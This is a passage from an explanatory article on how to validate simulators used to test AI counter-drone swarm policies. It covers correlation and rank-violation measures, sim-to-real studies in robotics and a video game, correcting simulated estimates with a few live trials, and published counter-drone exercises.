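Palmas's study is research, so it did not have to meet such rules, but they are a useful standard for judging its conclusions. An accreditation plan would have to replace "a viable path into real defence systems" with a specific use, such as ranking two policies for one site against fifty preprogrammed drones. Testers would then know which real trials they needed.

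### Predicting the level and predicting the order

A simulator must predict a policy's real score to show that the policy will be reliable in the field, but it only has to rank policies correctly to show that one will outperform the others.

The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely pairs of simulated and real scores follow a straight line. If policy i scores x_i in simulation and y_i in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

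r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line, and around 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Mean maximum rank violation measures errors in how a simulation ranks policies. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated tests for robot arms, took the measure from an earlier benchmark called SIMPLER. A violation occurs when one policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality, and its size is the difference between their real scores. For each policy, researchers take the largest violation that involves it, or zero if there is none, and then average these values over all the policies.

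Here are three invented policies, with higher scores being better.

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The averages are 0.733 in simulation and 0.433 in reality. The top of the correlation formula comes to 0.0367, and the two sums of squares are 0.0867 and 0.0467, so

r = 0.0367/√(0.0867 × 0.0467) ≈ 0.58

The simulator ranks A above B, but B's real score is 0.2 higher. It correctly places C below both. The largest ranking violations are therefore 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, which average about 0.13. Although the correlation is 0.58, an owner who installed the best policy in simulation would get a real score of 0.4 when 0.6 was available.

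Keeping the same simulated scores and changing the real ones shows how differently the measures behave.

| Real scores of A, B and C | Correlation | Mean maximum rank violation | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.84, 0.86, 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the middle row, every real score is half the simulated one. The correlation and the ranking are perfect, but anyone relying on the simulated scores would expect twice the real performance. In the last row, the policy that scores best in simulation is again not the best in reality, but choosing it lowers the real score by only 0.02. Researchers who want to show both that a policy has an advantage in the field and that it is reliable there need to report the overestimate as well as the correlation and the rank violation.

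### Why one learned policy and one rule are too few

A straight line fits any two points exactly. If researchers tested only Palmas's learned policy and hand-written rule in the field, the correlation between simulated and real scores would therefore have to be 1 if the learned policy won again or −1 if the rule won, unless the two tied. The rank violation would depend on a single comparison, and a simulator that ranked policies at random would get that comparison right half the time.

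Comparing more policies makes a better test. A random ranking would put three policies in the right order one time in six, and five policies one time in 120. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 with three policies, 0.88 with five and 0.63 with ten. A defence study could include rules that target the closest drone or the drone with the shortest time to impact, a corrected version of the published rule, and learned policies from several training seeds.

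Adding a very poor policy to the test can make the simulator look better than it is. If researchers add a random policy to the invented example, with a simulated score of 0.1 and a real score of 0.05, the correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.89, although the simulator still ranks A and B wrongly. Almost any simulator can distinguish a random policy from a sensible one, but the owner needs help choosing between policies that are closer in quality.

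Researchers who have only two policies can measure the learned policy's advantage in both simulation and real tests under many conditions, such as different swarm sizes and entry sides. The correlation between the simulated and real advantages across these conditions shows whether the simulator predicts where learning helps most. This would help an owner choose between the two policies, but it would not show how well the simulator ranks other policies.

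### Paired tests with robot arms

Roboticists have run the most thorough comparisons of this kind. Sedlacek and colleagues tested three general-purpose models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran the models on a real arm in their laboratory and on a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings, with seven tasks and five kinds of change, such as a different camera position or object. They collected nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts and scored each attempt's progress from 0 to 1. When the task was to put an object into a container, for example, the robot earned 0.2 each for reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, moving it close to the container and getting it inside.

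Sedlacek and colleagues found that real and simulated progress were strongly correlated and close in value, so the simulator predicted the amount of progress as well as the ranking. Rank violation was low, and the correlation remained high under each kind of change. All these results come from a scene that the models had not seen in training.

They also report a p-value below 0.001 for every correlation, but this is a much weaker finding because the test checks only whether the correlation could be zero. With 800 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.12 would already pass. The closeness of the points to the line and the number of real attempts are better evidence, although the attempts, if spread evenly, come to only seven or eight for each combination of model, task and change. With three models, there are also only three pairs to rank.

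X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between progress scores in its simulator, X2Real, and on a real robot. The company trained one policy entirely on real data, ran it on eight tasks in both settings, and correlated the eight pairs of scores. The result shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that policy, but not whether it ranks different policies correctly.

Eight points also leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.97 for the progress correlation of 0.84, and about 0.07 to 0.95 for the success-rate correlation of 0.74. On the five easier tasks, the company found correlations of 0.99 for progress and 0.96 for success, so the three tasks that need precise movements account for most of the disagreement.

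The individual tasks are more informative than the correlation. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. In simulation, the glasses' legs could fold when the robot misplaced them, and the policy could not recover from this unfamiliar situation. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. In one pair of attempts the company compares, however, the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated one needed about ten. The company writes that this happened in nearly every episode. Real and simulated scores can therefore be close even when the robot behaves differently, and they might diverge if the time limit were shorter.

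X Square Robot had adjusted the arm's control settings in this simulator until the simulated arm followed recorded movements to within millimetres of the real one. The failure with the glasses illustrates DOT&E's advice to validate the full system, because matching the arm's movements did not make the whole task realistic.

### An agent trained in the simulator

The models in *REALM* and the policy in X Square Robot's test learned from real robots, so the simulator was new to them. Palmas's policy learned in the same simulator that later tested it. Its score could therefore depend on behaviour that works only in that simulator, even if simulated and real scores agree well for policies trained on real data.

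In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) studied a policy trained in simulation. The paper is about connected devices, in which a small computer reads sensors and sends commands to equipment. As a cheap and safe example, they set up a computer to play the video game Breakout by watching another computer's screen through a camera and pressing keys on an emulated keyboard.

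They compared three set-ups. In the simulation, the agent received exact images from the game, which waited for each decision. In the intermediate set-up, the agent received camera images instead, and the game still waited. The full real system also used camera images, but it added the emulated keyboard, which held each key down for about 0.12 seconds, and the game did not wait. They trained one agent in each set-up for 10 million steps and tested each for 100 episodes. The table gives the interquartile mean of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human.

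| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.6 |
| Simulation | Camera images only | 0.006 |
| Simulation | Full real system | 0.02 |
| Camera images only | Camera images only | 0.65 |
| Full real system | Full real system | 0.49 |

The agent trained in simulation fell from more than eleven times the human score to almost random play. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a decline of about 1,160%, because the drop was 11.6 times the human score. As a share of its simulated score, the agent lost 99.8%.

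The staged design shows that the camera alone was enough to ruin the agent's performance. The camera's images were slightly distorted, darker and more blurred than the originals, which would hardly trouble a human player. The test cannot show how much the keyboard and the continuous play would have lowered the score by themselves, because the camera had already brought it close to the minimum.

The agents trained with real equipment could still play the task, so the near-total failure came largely from the mismatch between training and use. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the agent trained in simulation learned from perfect images. The drone policies trained with domain randomisation later flew successfully, which suggests that such failures are avoidable. Zhou and colleagues did not run the agents trained on real equipment in the simulation, so the study shows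 a gap between simulated and real scores but not whether the simulation would rank the agents in the wrong order.

### From one robot to a swarm

Even a simulator that predicts single-robot performance very well may predict swarm engagements poorly, because the defence must divide its time among many drones. Suppose a simulated defence has time to deal with 40 of 50 drones, but each one takes 10% longer in reality. The real defence would deal with only about 36, and the number getting through would rise from 10 to nearly 14. A test with one drone would reveal the 10% timing error, but not the roughly 36% increase in drones getting through.

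The unit of evidence is also larger in swarm defence. It is the whole attack rather than the single drone, because fifty drones in one attack share the weather, the sensors and the same four effectors, and so are not fifty independent trials. Fifty separate attempts with a robot arm can be fairly independent. A technician can also put the arm's objects back in the same place each time, but testers can't reproduce the wind from one attack to the next.

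Testers also can't let armed drones hit a real site, so they have to calculate the damage from where the drones arrived. The "real" score therefore still depends on models of explosions and of the site's value. An attacker may also change plans after seeing the defence, unlike a spoon in a robot test. In the drone races, agreement between simulation and reality on flight speed did not guarantee agreement on who won.

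Real and simulated swarm tests are easier to pair if the drones follow preprogrammed paths, as Palmas's do. Testers can record the drones' true positions during a live attack and feed the same paths to the simulator, so both scores refer to the same attack.

### Correcting many simulated attacks with a few real ones

A few real trials are not enough to estimate a policy's performance precisely by themselves, but they can correct a large number of simulated attacks. Suppose researchers simulate N attacks, with damage S_i in attack i. They also run n live attacks with damage R_j, and simulate each of those as well. The estimated real average is

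(1/N) × ΣS_i + (1/n) × Σ(R_j − S_j)

The first term is the average simulated damage, and the second is the average amount by which real damage exceeded simulated damage in the paired attacks. If the live attacks are a random sample of the attacks the estimate is meant to cover, the second term removes the simulator's average error, however large it is.

If the two sets of attacks are independent, the variance of the estimate is

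s_sim²/N + s_diff²/n

where s_sim is the standard deviation of simulated damage and s_diff is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If real and simulated damage both have a standard deviation of s and their correlation is ρ, then s_diff = s × √(2 − 2ρ).

In an invented example, 10,000 simulated attacks give an average damage of 41%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In ten live attacks, damage averages 8 points higher than in the matching simulations, and the correlation between live and simulated damage is 0.8. The corrected estimate is 41 + 8 = 49%. The standard deviation of the differences is 9.5 points, so the standard error is 3.0 points. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 56%, which is wider than usual because there are only ten differences.

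Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the ten live attacks. The simulated attacks contribute a standard error of only 0.15 points, so running a million of them would make no visible difference. Ten live attacks alone would give a standard error of 4.7 points, and adding the simulations makes the estimate as precise as 25 live attacks alone would.

| Correlation between real and simulated damage | Standard error of the corrected estimate | Number of live attacks alone that would be as precise |
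|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 points | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 10 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 points | 25 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 points | 100 |

When the correlation ρ is below 0.5, including the simulated results gives a worse estimate than using the live attacks alone. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying every simulated value in the formula by a weight λ between 0 and 1. With equal standard deviations, the best weight is ρ, so a simulator whose results are uncorrelated with the live ones gets a weight of zero. However, researchers have to estimate the weight from data, and ten pairs give only a rough value.

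The same correction works for the difference between two policies. Suppose researchers stage ten live attacks and fly each one twice along the same paths, once against each policy. Suppose also that the learned policy's advantage is on average 3 points smaller than in the matching simulations, and that the standard deviation of these differences is 12 points. Palmas's simulated advantage of 11.4 points would then become 8.4, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 17.0. The learned policy would probably be better in the field too, but these trials would not quite establish that, because the interval includes zero.

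Sedlacek and colleagues take this general approach with SureSim, a recent method that supplements a small number of real robot trials with many simulated ones to get reliable results. The method in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* also corrects a simulator, but to find failures rather than to estimate an average.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, recommends formal statistical tests to compare live and simulated data, but these can miss real differences when there are few trials. In the example with ten pairs, a standard test would miss a true gap of 8 points about a third of the time, so finding no significant difference would be weak support for the simulator. Testers would do better to agree beforehand on the largest acceptable gap, say 5 points, and accept the simulator only if the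 whole interval for the gap lies within that limit.

The correction applies only to conditions like those of the live trials. If all ten took place on calm days with a dozen drones, they don't measure the simulator's error with fifty drones in strong wind. The trials also correct only the average score, not the estimated risk of rare, serious losses. Ten live attacks without a serious loss would still be compatible with serious losses in as many as 26% of attacks, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

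### From recorded data to live trials

Researchers can test many of the simulator's assumptions before staging a live attack. Each step below replaces more simulated parts with real ones, much as Zhou and colleagues' set-ups did.

| Test | What is real | What it could refute | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded sensor data | Sensor readings of flying drones | That sensors never miss a drone, or that their errors are independent | How the policy's choices change what happens next |
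| Hardware in the loop | The defence's computer, data links and turning mechanism | The simulated delays and turning times | Sensors, drones and hits |
| Live flights with calculated hits | Drones, sensors and turning mechanism | That the defence can track and choose among real drones in time | Hit probabilities and damage reports |
| Small live trials with working effectors | Everything except the damage and the size of the attack | The simulated hit probabilities | Overload by a large swarm, and an attacker who adapts |

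A team could start with recorded data, flying drones past the site's sensors once and then replaying the readings to any number of policies. If the sensors lost one drone in ten for several seconds at a time, the recording would refute the assumption that the policy always sees all fifty, without any live firing. Because a recording can't respond to the policy, it can show which drone the policy would have chosen, but not whether the next few seconds would have gone better or worse.

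In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator feeds simulated drones to the real equipment, which has to react in real time. Zhou and colleagues point out that a simulated environment usually waits for the policy's decision, and this test removes that convenience. In live flights, calculating hits instead of making real ones removes one source of uncertainty from the experiment, as the virtual target did in the fixed-wing tests.

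Small trials are much better at refuting a simulator than at confirming it. Suppose the simulator predicts that a defence will stop every drone in 90% of attacks by five drones. If the defence did this in only five of ten live attacks, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, since a result that poor or worse would occur in only about one in 600 such trials if the prediction were right. Success in all ten would be consistent with the prediction, but a defence with a true success rate of 75% would also achieve this about 6% of the time. Before each test, the team should write down its prediction and what result would count against it. Otherwise it can adjust the simulator after every surprise and never learn how well the simulator predicts.

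An adjusted simulator needs to be tested on new trials, just as a policy retrained on held-out conditions does. When X Square Robot matched simulated arm movements to real ones, it used one set of recorded movements to fit the settings, another to choose among them and a third for the final check.

### Published live tests against swarms

Armed forces and companies have already staged attacks with many drones. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* reports the largest of these examples, a Pentagon demonstration of eight counter-drone systems against swarms of up to 50 drones. Drones of different types attacked simultaneously from different directions and at different speeds. Palmas's simulator uses the same number of drones, but they all enter from one side. Testers could use the demonstration to validate a simulator if they ran the same attacks in simulation and published both sets of results.

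Other exercises combine real and virtual targets. ASDNews' *Dutch Navy Shoots Down Swarms of Drones During 1st International Sharpshooter Exercise* (2025) describes three days of live firing by the ship HNLMS Evertsen off the Welsh coast. QinetiQ, the defence company that runs the exercise, simulated swarm attacks with target drones, an uncrewed boat and virtual elements. Adding virtual targets is a sensible way to create a large attack with few aircraft, but a model still determines how those targets behave. To use such an exercise for validation, testers would have to report results for the real and virtual targets separately.

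NATO's official exercises have broader aims. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA, 2026) tried counter-drone systems with Latvian forces at Baltic Trust 26 and emphasises operator training, realistic military conditions and systems that work together. At an earlier NATO exercise, TIE24, 450 participants from 22 countries tested whether more than 60 systems and technologies could connect and operate together, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NATO tests counter drone tech during interoperability exercise*. Such a test could refute the assumption that every sensor's readings reach the policy in a usable form, but it isn't designed to show whether the policy then chooses the right drone.

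Companies' own claims need more caution. Chomsky's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* reports the US company Fortem Technologies' claim that five of its drones autonomously captured all five attacking drones. The company believes this was the first fully autonomous test of its kind. Even if independent observers confirmed every capture, the test would provide only one successful engagement, which is compatible with almost any success rate.

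Large live tests will probably remain too rare to replace simulation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots and other physical systems, that real attempts use time, equipment, energy and human effort, and that a failure can do lasting damage. Even for a harmless video game, Zhou and colleagues needed 19 days to train an agent on real equipment, but about seven hours in simulation. Repeating Palmas's 500 test attacks with real drones would take 25,000 drone flights for each policy. Showing that serious losses occur in fewer than one attack in 1,000 would take at least 150,000 flights, and an accident or a change in the weather could spoil the comparison.

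The US military accepts this argument in principle. Even before the current manual, DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016) described simulation as an important element of some operational evaluations, such as those of new systems designed for areas an opponent tries to close off.

Researchers could also use the simulator to choose live trials, by searching thousands of simulated attacks for the most damaging and staging a few of those with real drones. If the policy coped well with them, the simulator's predictions about the policy's weaknesses would need revision. These trials are not a random sample, so the team should leave their results out of the ordinary correction to simulated scores and reserve part of the flying budget for attacks drawn at random.
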